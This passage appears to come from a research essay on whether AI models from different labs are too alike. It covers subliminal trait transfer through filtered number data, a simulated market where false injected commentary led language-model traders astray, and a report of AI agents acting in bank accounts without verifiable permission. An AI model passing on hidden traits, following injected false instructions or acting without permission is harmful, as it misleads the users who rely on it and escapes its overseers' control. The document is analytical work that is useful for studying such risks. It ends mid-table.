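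Even perfect filtering may not stop a student model from copying the traits of the teacher model whose outputs it trains on. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that a student can pick up its teacher's traits from data unrelated to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure. A researcher tells the teacher that it loves cats and asks it to continue sequences of random numbers. A program discards every reply that contains anything but numbers. The student trains on the remaining replies, and then names the cat as its favourite animal much more often than before.

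Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely depends on a shared starting point: teacher and student must come from the same base model, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also notes. A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why. Let Δ be the small difference between the teacher's parameters and the starting point, and let J describe how the model's outputs change when its parameters change. On a given input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about J·Δ. One training step that shrinks the squared gap moves the student's parameters by η·Jᵀ·J·Δ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this move and the teacher's own change is

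Δᵀ · (η · Jᵀ · J · Δ) = η · |J·Δ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the direction in which the teacher changed, even when it trains only on numbers. A student with a different starting point has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Later experiments mostly support the condition that teacher and student share a base model, though traits sometimes transfer weakly between different ones. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found a similar pattern for skills. After training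 on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, a student with the same base model improved at counting letters from about 27% to 60% accuracy, while a student with a different base model gained almost nothing.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used very small models to test which part of the shared starting point matters. It compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. The table gives the share of students that became more likely than any control to name the teacher's favourite animal, and the median gain in that probability among those students.

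| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial parameters, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not initial parameters | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a method that uses less computing power because it trains only a small add-on. Tang and colleagues also adjusted all the parameters but still found the effect.

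Rival frontier labs pretrain their own base models, so hidden transfer through unrelated data is probably a minor cause of similarity between them. It is more likely to matter within one lab, or among the many companies that build on the same open model. But the answers that labs take from rivals are mostly ordinary text and code, and ordinary text may carry traits further. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which natural language passed a hidden preference between different model families.

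### Staff who change labs

Researchers take knowledge with them when they move between labs. Some of it is tacit, meaning hard to put into writing, such as how to sense early that a training run is going wrong. They also know which methods failed. Suppose a lab tries 20 ways to train a model to use a spreadsheet and two of them work. A researcher who joins a rival can point it to those two. The rival avoids repeating the 18 failures, but both labs end up using the same methods, and the rival never finds out whether one of the 18 would have worked on its own model.

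California makes such moves easy because its law has voided nearly all non-compete agreements since the 19th century. A researcher can leave OpenAI and join a rival immediately, though taking files is still illegal. Axios notes that the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing staff from joining competitors for up to a year.

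In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) looked for an effect of California's rule. They found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters in other states. Rates in other Californian clusters were similar to Silicon Valley's, which suggests the cause is something about the state, such as its law. But outside the computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere, although the law applied to them too. So the law may permit movement that happens only where companies have other reasons to compete for staff.

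Frontier labs compete for each other's staff. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Winds Down Involvement With Scale AI* reports a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had made offers of $100 million to lure OpenAI's staff. Staff can also carry a supplier's knowledge to a lab. When Wang left Scale for Meta, he told colleagues that he would take a few of them along, according to Fortune (2025). SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse, though this figure doesn't show how many people moved. If staff do spread methods when they move, such an uneven flow should push Anthropic toward OpenAI's methods much more than it pushes OpenAI toward Anthropic's.

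*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) gives a broader, sociological explanation, describing three pressures that make organisations in one field grow alike. Governments and powerful partners impose the same requirements on all of them. Managers who are unsure what works copy organisations that seem successful. Professionals with the same training bring the same ideas of good practice wherever they work. The paper mentions staff turnover as one way practices spread. It also predicts that organisations will be more alike when they depend on the same few sources of vital resources, as labs that share data suppliers roughly do.

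All three pressures seem to apply to frontier labs. Nobody knows which training method will produce the next big improvement, so copying the current leader is a reasonable bet for each lab, even if the field as a whole would learn more from a wider range of attempts. But DiMaggio and Powell wrote about how organisations are structured and run, and two labs with similar teams, methods and meetings could still build models that make different mistakes. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer measured job changes, not products, so their study doesn't show that similar labs build similar models either.

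People also change jobs because they disagree with their employer. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted to approach safety differently. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, which said it would release no product before a safe superintelligence. In December 2025 The Information described a trend of new labs that want to try approaches they say OpenAI and Anthropic have overlooked. If people move to labs that share their convictions, labs could become more different over time.

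It is hard to tell from Anthropic and OpenAI which effect is stronger. Raman and colleagues place the two companies in the same cluster of capability profiles years after their split, yet the best detectors can almost always distinguish their models' writing. Researchers could test the influence of staff more directly by checking whether a lab's models become more like a rival's after it hires a senior researcher from that rival. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because a lab that has already decided to work on coding will naturally hire the people who built a rival's coding model.

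## Whether similar models fail together

The fourth of the five claims is that similarity between models makes them fail together in actual use, across many users and institutions. Direct evidence is scarce, so much of the argument rests on a simulated stock market, a 1980s experiment on computer programs, and banking theory.

### From a shared mistake to widespread harm

A shared weakness has to pass through four stages before it does systemic harm. Suppose a false story spreads that a chipmaker's main factory has burned down.

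1. Many models receive the same trigger at about the same time, in this case the false story.
2. They respond alike, and recommend selling the chipmaker's shares.
3. Many institutions use these models and act on the recommendation.
4. No independent check stops them. Nobody phones the factory, and no investor who knows the truth buys enough of the cheap shares to hold the price up.

If 1,000 funds hold the shares, 40% of them rely on language models, 60% of those models recommend selling and staff block half of the sales, then 120 funds sell. Similarity between the models affects only the 60% figure. Halving the percentage of funds that rely on models would help as much as halving the percentage of models that recommend selling.

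An attacker could also deliberately cause similar models to fail together, because the models may share weaknesses to the same hostile inputs. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe this as part of "monoculture collapse" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes harms that add up from collective harms, which exceed the sum of the harms to individual victims. Whether similarity between models matters at all depends on which kind of harm is involved.

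Suppose each of 100 banks has a 1% chance of making a serious lending error in any year. If the errors are independent, about one bank a year makes one. If the banks always err together, all 100 do so about once a century. The average is one error a year in both cases. Similarity increases the expected damage only if 100 simultaneous errors do more than 100 times the damage of one. In banking they may well, because customers of a single failed bank can move to another. Hiring is similar for applicants, because a rejection hurts more when there are no other firms left to try. But a thousand cooks who get the same bad recipe are no worse off than if each had got a different bad one.

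### How many independent opinions several models are worth

Averaging several models' estimates removes errors that point in different directions and keeps errors that point the same way. Suppose N models estimate the same quantity, the errors of each have variance s², and the average correlation between two models' errors is r. The sum of the errors then contains N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of r·s². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

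(1 − r)·s²/N + r·s²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't depend on N, so adding models can't reduce the variance below the second term.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to language models that trade shares, and its results imply an r of about 0.48. With eight models, the variance is (0.52/8 + 0.48)·s², or 0.545·s². About 1.8 independent models (1/0.545) would give the same variance.

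| Number of models | Variance if independent | Variance if r = 0.48 | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 s² | 1.00 s² | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.50 s² | 0.74 s² | 1.4 |
| 8 | 0.125 s² | 0.545 s² | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.01 s² | 0.485 s² | 2.1 |

The second model helps noticeably, and the next 98 together add less than one independent opinion.

The formula ignores constant errors, which matter for systemic risk. If every model overvalues every house by 10%, this adds nothing to the variance or the correlation, but the average of their valuations is still 10% too high.

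The average correlation also isn't enough to work out how often all the models fail at once. Suppose each of eight models is wrong about 10% of the time, and the average correlation is again 0.48. Some trigger might make all eight fail together about 5% of the time, with the models otherwise erring independently. Or the eight could be two groups of four identical models, with a correlation of only 0.09 between the groups, in which case all eight would be wrong together 1.8% of the time. Both rates are far higher than the one in 100 million expected from independent models, but the first is nearly three times the second, even though the average correlation is the same.

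### A simulated market of language models

Ross and colleagues first measured how similarly models trade. They gave seven models 64 invented situations that differed in the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model responded to each situation five times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

They then divided each model's trading into two parts. One part corrects the price, for example by buying a share worth $120 that sells for $100. They estimated this part by fitting a straight line relating the model's trades to the gap between value and price. The other part is whatever the line doesn't explain. For each of the 21 pairs among the seven models, they calculated the correlation between the unexplained parts.

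Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations, whether Ross and colleagues measured capability by arena ratings or by MMLU-Pro scores. Capability and shared provider together explained 58% of the variation between pairs when they used MMLU-Pro scores and just under half when they used arena ratings. Coming from the same company had no statistically significant effect with either measure. The variance of unexplained trading was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 for a large group, so even an unlimited number of such models would remove only about half of it.

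The next experiment simulated a market for a single stock over 100 rounds. The stock's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Copies of one language model traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. The price moved in proportion to the difference between buying and selling. Each copy received the current price, recent prices, its own holdings and a slightly unreliable estimate of the true value.

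When the language models had this information, they behaved alike but mostly sensibly. The price stayed closer to the true value as their share of the traders grew, and this held for all three models tested.

Ross and colleagues then added eight pieces of commentary in every round. In the neutral version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions. In the hostile version, each comment included a claim that the estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high and an instruction to trade on a lower estimate. When language models made up the whole market, the hostile version produced pricing errors five to seven times as large as those in a market of noise traders alone.

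| Model | Pricing error with accurate information | Orders in the right direction, neutral comments | Orders in the right direction, false comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (Flash in the commentary test) | 1.33 | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.69 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.10 | 100% | 42% |

The pricing errors are measured in the same units as the share price, in a market with no noise traders. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, had the largest errors, probably because it traded cautiously. It placed the smallest orders for a given gap, so the price took longer to adjust. With the false comments, more than half its orders pushed the price in the wrong direction.

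### Limits of the simulation

The statistical evidence linking capability to correlation is weaker than it looks. The 21 pairs come from seven models, so each model appears in six pairs, but the regression treats the pairs as independent. The paper lists eight models for this experiment but describes using seven. The weakest of the eight, Llama 3.2 3B, has an arena rating 158 points below the next weakest. If it was one of the seven and traded erratically, six of the 21 pairs would combine low capability with low correlation, and that one model could account for much of the trend.

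Random behaviour also lowers measured correlations. If two models' trading habits have a correlation of 0.6, but half of the variation in one model's answers is random, the measured correlation drops to 0.42 (0.6 × √0.5). Weak models are probably more random, so capable models could look more alike just because their habits are easier to measure. Averaging five answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

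As Ross and colleagues acknowledge, the unexplained part of a model's trading isn't necessarily a mistake either. If two models both sensibly take analysts into account, their unexplained trading will be correlated. The same is true if both stop increasing their orders once the gap is large, because a straight line will fit both poorly in the same way. The 0.48 correlation therefore measures shared habits, and the correlation between actual errors could be much lower.

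The finding about providers matters most in practice, but the evidence for it is thin. The eight listed models are two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. An experiment that small could easily miss a large effect. Ross and colleagues nevertheless conclude that using models from more providers does not address the main driver of correlated failures. They didn't test this in their market simulations, which each used a single model.

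Under their own theory, mixing model families could still help. The theory divides the unexplained trading into a part shared by models from one family, a part shared by all traders in the same circumstances, and a part unique to each trader. If these make up 20%, 30% and 50% of the variance, two traders from the same family have a correlation of 0.5, and two from different families have a correlation of 0.3. Eight traders from one family are then equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and eight from different families to 2.6. Some of what the traders shared was also a product of the setup, because they all started with the same portfolio and tended to run out of cash or shares together, which real funds would not do.

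The commentary test shows what happens when everyone receives and follows the same false advice, which may have little to do with how similar the models are. Eight very different models would have done the same damage if they had all accepted the comments. Giving each trader different comments, or giving false ones to only half the traders, would help separate the effect of shared information from that of shared behaviour. The market also had no informed traders, since the other traders acted at random. A real market has investors who make money by spotting wrong prices, though they may not have enough capital to outweigh the crowd.

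The simulation is good evidence that a population of language models can stabilise a market when information is accurate and destabilise it when information is false. It is much weaker evidence that rival labs' models are too similar for mixing them to help.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same task, and the system acts on the majority's answer. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by too much. The method works best if the teams make different mistakes.

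In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

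Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, only about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students' universities made little difference. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. The correlation between their failures was only 0.22. When failures are rare, even a correlation that looks modest can mean far more joint failures than would occur by chance.

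Voting still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson published enough counts to calculate how often a vote among three randomly chosen programs would go wrong, if we treat the vote as wrong whenever at least two of them fail.

| System | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | 702 |
| Three programs with a vote, using the actual joint failures | 37 |
| Three programs with a vote, if failures were independent | 1.1 |

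If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have been more than 30 times as reliable as it was. It was still 19 times as reliable as a single program. Similarly, a hospital or bank that consults models from three labs shouldn't multiply their error rates together, but a second and third model could still be well worth having.

Several students forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong when the computer rounds its numbers. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made two or more programs fail on the same test only eight times, so programs that share a mistake don't always fail together.

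About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the task may be harder than others, which would cause programs to fail together. They also suggest that testing may catch unusual mistakes and leave common ones. If labs' testing works similarly, it could help explain why Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share a larger fraction of their errors.

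Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, where they accused some of the critics of misdescribing the work. The original paper was fairly cautious and didn't claim that the method never works. It covered versions of one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Butler and Finelli later argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming that versions of extremely reliable software fail independently. An aircraft's control software, for example, must fail so rarely that nobody could run enough tests to count the joint failures.

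Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) says interest in the method has revived because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program. The 27 students had different teachers and textbooks, so versions that all come from one model might share more faults than theirs did.

### When every bank diversifies in the same way

Institutions can also become alike because each is being careful. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) showed how this happens with banks' investments. Spreading its money over many assets makes a bank less likely to fail, but if all banks spread their money over the same assets, they become more likely to fail together.

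To illustrate the dilemma, suppose there are two banks and two assets. Each asset has a 5% chance of losing all its value and a 15% chance of losing a fifth of it, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses at least 60% of its money. A bank that splits its money equally between the assets therefore fails only if both lose all their value, or if one does and the other loses a fifth.

| | Each bank owns a different asset | Both banks own half of each |
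|---|---|---|
| A given bank fails | 5% | 1.75% |
| Exactly one bank fails | 9.5% | 0% |
| Both banks fail | 0.25% | 1.75% |

Diversifying cuts each bank's risk of failure by almost two thirds, so either bank would choose it. But it also makes the banks identical and a double failure seven times as likely. A regulator should prefer the banks to differ only if a double failure does more than about 6.3 times the damage of a single one. Below that threshold, for example at three or four times the damage, the expected damage is lower if the banks are identical.

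The same thing could happen with advice from AI models. Suppose five banks each use a different lab's model to value property, and the models' errors are independent with variance s². If every bank instead averages all five models' valuations, the variance of each bank's error falls to s²/5, but all five banks make the same error. The average error across the banks has variance s²/5 in both cases, so a market price that depends on that average would be equally accurate. But if the banks all use the averaged valuation and it is badly wrong, none of them will have got it right.

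This is a reason to distinguish variety within an institution from variety between institutions. A bank that follows good advice and uses several labs' models protects itself, but it may also become more like every other bank that does the same.

### What financial authorities expect

Central banks take correlated behaviour seriously, but they mostly describe it as a possibility. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) described two ways common models could cause trouble. Weaknesses in widely used models might lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and lend to the wrong borrowers. Trading models might also lead firms to take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis, though fully autonomous AI trading did not appear to be widespread at the time. Firms' own checks on the models may also be weak, since about half of the firms in a 2024 survey only partly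 understood the AI they used.

British MPs accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed, and Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that it is running simulations to test whether AI agents would herd and make a sell-off worse. In June, a workshop of the Bank's AI Consortium looked at a different problem, technical services that many firms share. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe these as possible common points of failure.

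EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports on a speech that US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr gave on 16 November 2026. Barr said that traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data could react to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated input could then disrupt markets more widely. He added that traders did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading.

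Barr also described how AI agents could cause a bank run without any model making a mistake. Agents that manage people's savings might detect signs of strain at a bank and move the money automatically. Each agent could be right to do so, because the last depositors to leave a failing bank may have to wait for their money. But if all the agents withdraw within minutes, they could bring down a bank that would have survived a slower withdrawal. Making every model more accurate would not prevent such a run. Barr said that major banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable permission.

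Two days later the European Central Bank published Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study found that institutions relying on the same few providers can face shared risks even when they use AI for different tasks. A bank that uses AI to check for fraud and a fund that uses it to pick shares would both be in difficulty if their common provider went offline, no matter how much rival labs' models differed.

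When financial authorities call AI a systemic risk, they are often worried about something other than similar models failing together. In the Federal Reserve's November survey, 87% of contacts named AI as a salient risk, but Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that they pointed to cyberattacks, complicated financing and the possibility that a slowdown in AI earnings would set off a broad fall in share prices. These risks are real, but the 87% figure is not evidence that experts fear similar models. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) describes similar warnings from the Financial Stability Board, an international body, and from American and Canadian regulators about high share prices, borrowing by small investors and cyberattacks.

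### Whether it has already happened

There seems to be no well-documented case of language models from different labs making the same mistake at the same time and causing large-scale harm. The closest cases only partly fit that description. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 affected one lab. The Cloudflare failure disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude, but the cause was a shared network, not anything the models did. The flattering version of GPT-4o reached a huge number of people at once, but it came only from OpenAI.

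The 2010 Flash Crash is the usual precedent for machines that act alike. Ross and colleagues say that trading algorithms with similar rules briefly erased almost $1 trillion of market value. The crash shows that fast automated systems can move a market together, which makes the fourth claim plausible. But those algorithms were far simpler than language models, so it doesn't show that today's models would do the same.

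The lack of a known incident is only mildly reassuring, because many shared failures, unlike a market crash, would leave no obvious trace. If models from three labs all undervalued the same kind of work experience, thousands of applicants would receive ordinary rejection letters from different companies. Each company would see only its own decisions, and none of the applicants would know which model had screened their résumé.

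## When similarity lowers risk

Similarity between models can also make failures less harmful. A business can replace a failed model more easily if another one does the same job, and when someone finds a fault in one model, labs with similar models can check for it in their own. Some researchers argue that even a single algorithm used by everyone is less dangerous than its critics think.

### Switching after a failure

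When the US government's order took Fable 5 offline for two weeks in June 2026, a business that could switch to another model the same day would have lost very little. Suppose 100 firms are split evenly between two labs' models. Each model has a 10% chance per year of a two-week outage, and a firm loses $10,000 for every day without a model. There is also a 2% chance per year that both models have the same serious defect, which would cost each firm $200,000. The table gives the average yearly loss per firm, ignoring the small chance that both models are down at once.

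| Cause of loss | Switching takes ten days | Switching takes one day |
|---|---|---|
| Outages | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Shared defect | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total | $14,000 | $5,000 |

Easy switching cuts the average loss by almost two-thirds. But it doesn't reduce the loss in the worst event, when both models have the same defect and the 100 firms lose a combined $20 million. If the similarity that makes switching easy also makes shared defects more common, the whole gain disappears once the chance of a shared defect reaches 6.5% per year.

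It doesn't necessarily make them more common, though. To switch quickly, a firm needs a model that is about as good at the same tasks and works with the same software, but that model doesn't have to make the same mistakes. The argument therefore supports similar performance levels and capability profiles, but not correlated errors.

Being able to switch labs also protects customers against price rises. It protects them against an outage only if the remaining lab has enough computing capacity for everyone who switches. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) warn in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that a long outage at HireVue could disrupt hiring at thousands of employers. More than 60% of the Fortune 100 used HireVue's screening software in 2023, so its rivals might struggle to take on its customers.

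### Finding a fault once

Similar models may also be easier to repair, because a fault in one is probably a fault in the others. Suppose ten labs' models each give 1,000 people a day the same harmful advice, and someone has to collect 5,000 cases before the fault becomes obvious. If the labs pool their reports, they notice it after half a day, when 5,000 people have received the advice. If they don't, each lab needs five days, and 50,000 people receive it. Ten unrelated faults would also have reached 50,000 people, so the benefit of similarity in this example comes entirely from sharing reports.

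Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that hiring discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when every firm uses the same algorithm, because the outcomes follow directly from a single ranking. Rival labs' models are similar but not identical, however, so each lab would still have to repair its own, and a repair that works on one model might fail on another.

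Records from the hiring company pymetrics provide a partial test. The company used applicants' results in online games to recommend or reject them for its clients' jobs. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records from 2018 to 2022, covering 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But when the researchers looked at each position separately, about 11% of those with enough data fell below 0.8 for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. These positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications.

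A single supplier made this study possible, because no one employer could have seen the pattern. But the supplier's own researchers had published only combined figures, which looked fine, and the problem emerged only when outsiders got access to the records.

Attackers who find a weakness in one model can also exploit it in others that share the same safeguards. Whether common safeguards help therefore depends partly on whether labs tend to find weaknesses before attackers do, and on how quickly they warn one another.

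### The price of a different model

Adding a second model can increase error if that model is much less accurate than the first. Suppose one model's estimates have an error variance of 1 and a second, independent model's have a variance of 4. Their plain average has a variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than the first model alone. Giving the better model 80% of the weight lowers the variance to 0.8, but the user has to know which model is better.

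The risk of deliberate misuse depends more on the least safe model available than on the average one. If nine models refuse 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack and a tenth refuses 80%, attackers will use the tenth. Variety can help attackers even when all the models are equally safe. Suppose each of ten models complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Someone who tries all ten gets help with 5% of requests if the models all comply with the same ones, but with 40% if they fail independently.

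Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when several decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the ones they used before.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why variety has value. Half of all applicants are highly productive, and two firms together have enough jobs for half of the applicants. Each firm's AI agent reads either CVs or letters, which are equally informative. If both agents read CVs, 69% of the people hired are highly productive. If one reads letters instead, the figure is 73%, because the firm that reads letters can still hire a good applicant with a poor CV. CVs alone would do as well only if their random error were about 18% smaller. In this example, a second method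 is therefore worth having even if it is somewhat worse than the first, but not if it is much worse.

### Whether one algorithm shuts people out

Hedden and Raghavan examine the extreme case, in which one algorithm makes every decision of a certain kind. Raghavan was among those who warned about similarity in 2021. They reason that if the extreme case is fairly harmless, milder forms of similarity probably are too. They focus on hiring and assume that algorithms do all of it.

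The best-known objection is that a shared algorithm causes systemic exclusion. It has three steps:

1. If all firms use the same algorithm, an applicant who fails at one firm will fail at all of them.
2. More people will therefore end up without a job.
3. Excluding people in this way does them a serious wrong.

Hedden and Raghavan reject the first two steps. Firms that rank applicants identically can't all hire the same person, so the second firm takes the runner-up. With 100 applicants and 90 jobs, ten people will go without a job no matter how the firms choose.

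Hedden and Raghavan conclude that a shared algorithm could raise or lower the risk to minorities, depending on how biased the available algorithms are. Critics might object that a single algorithm is more likely to exclude a whole minority, since 90 different algorithms are unlikely to all rank its members last. But when firms use different algorithms, people can miss out without coming last. For example, someone whom every firm ranks second gets nothing if each firm hires a different favourite.

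Different algorithms also don't necessarily spread jobs more evenly over time. Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants. One firm ranks them A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, so A and C get the jobs. If both rankings reverse the next year, A and C get the jobs again.

Among the critics, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) already accept in *Picking on the Same Person* that some applicants must fail everywhere when there are too few jobs. They object that people who are consistently excluded can't take part in society as equals, so it matters who is left out and whether it is the same people every time. Hedden and Raghavan's examples show that different algorithms can exclude the same people repeatedly, but not that this happens as often as with a shared algorithm.

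Creel and Hellman argue that such exclusion is wrong even if the people excluded belong to no recognised group. Creel later argues that those people could reasonably object if there were an alternative with little downside, such as having each firm choose partly at random. Hedden and Raghavan, who also respond to Creel and Hellman, reply that a shared algorithm could use randomness too.

A stronger reply is that many decisions don't involve a fixed number of places. If a bank wrongly refuses someone an account, nobody else gets an account as a result. Suppose three banks each refuse 2% of honest customers by mistake. If they use the same model, 2% of honest customers can't open an account at any of them, compared with 0.0008% if their mistakes are independent. Bommasani and colleagues measure this kind of harm by dividing the observed rate of failing everywhere by the rate expected if decisions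 were independent, which here gives 2,500.

Most uses of language models are more like the bank than like hiring. When every model misdiagnoses a patient, nobody else gets a correct diagnosis as a result. Hedden and Raghavan say that medicine and criminal justice are structured differently from hiring and leave them to future work, so their reply to the exclusion objection does not settle the question for AI models in general.

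Among people in the pymetrics records who applied for ten positions, the company's models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce. Bommasani and colleagues then ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and every applicant would have received at least 52 recommendations. But applicants who kept to the kinds of job that people like them usually sought would have needed 25 applications, instead of 10, to bring their risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%.

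These figures don't show how much of the exclusion comes from similar algorithms, since independent recruiters would also turn down some of the same people. The company reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone in every application during that time. Bommasani and colleagues compare the records with an earlier experiment in which employers' decisions about fictitious applicants looked independent, but those applications were designed to be about equally appealing, which left employers little to agree on. The records also cover recommendations, not final hiring, so they don't test the claim that the number of people without jobs stays the same.

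Using the same components doesn't always make exclusion worse. In experiments Bommasani and colleagues reported in 2022, sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people more often. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. In the image tests, systems trained from scratch had more failures in common than systems adapted from the same base model.

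### Gaming, pooled knowledge and experiments

Hedden and Raghavan find good arguments on both sides about whether a shared algorithm reduces people's agency, meaning their ability to improve their own prospects. A shared algorithm might leave a rejected applicant with no way to do better, but only if it ignores things people can change, such as qualifications. When firms use different algorithms, people who can afford to send more applications have an advantage.

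A shared algorithm may also discourage tricks if it averages several different algorithms. Suppose stuffing a CV with keywords adds 10 points to one algorithm's score and nothing to any other's, while real training adds 3 points to every score. An applicant who faces only the first algorithm gains more from the keywords. If all firms use the average of five algorithms, including the first, the keywords add 2 points and training adds 3, so the applicant gains more from training. Five firms with separate algorithms might still encourage tricks, because an applicant needs only one job and can focus on fooling one firm.

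Objections about information are stronger, because separate algorithms can use different information, as in the example with CVs and letters. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a shared algorithm can combine all this information. If both firms in that example averaged the information from CVs and letters, 76% of the people hired would be highly productive, compared with 73% when each firm used a different source. In Hedden and Raghavan's own simulations, with 1,000 applicants, the combined algorithm also did best, separate algorithms were close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm came last.

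They concede that combining everything may be impractical, because someone must first collect the information and build all the separate algorithms. Combining everything also leaves every firm with the same remaining error, as happened to the banks in the earlier example that all averaged the same five valuations. Hedden and Raghavan add that firms can profit by finding information their rivals lack, which limits how bad a shared algorithm can get. In the theory they cite, firms that choose freely achieve at least half the best possible total value. Up to half could still be lost, though they say the loss is usually much smaller.

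The objection Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps most compelling is that a shared algorithm may stop experimenting too soon. If a better treatment happens to do poorly in its first few patients, an algorithm that always recommends whatever has worked best so far will drop it and never discover that it was better. Suppose this happens 20% of the time. If five groups keep separate records and their results are independent, all five will drop the treatment only 0.03% of the time. They prove that, when there are two options, separate groups identify the better one more often over a long enough period.

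The paper gives reasons why the problem may be smaller in practice. Companies such as Google and Netflix deliberately test options that don't look best, and a few users who ignore the recommendations can generate enough information for everyone. In hiring, firms have to try different people because they can't all employ the same one. Even so, separate algorithms did better than an ordinary shared one in the paper's hiring simulation. The objection also seems to apply to AI labs that all copy the current leader's training method.

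### Matching by default and on purpose

Two models can give the same answer because they are built alike, or because each is trying to match the other. Ballestero and colleagues call these *primary* and *strategic* monoculture. To tell the two apart, they asked 301 people and 16 language models to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. One group only had to give a valid answer. A second would earn a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and a third for giving a different one. The table shows how often two answers matched.

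| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | All pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|
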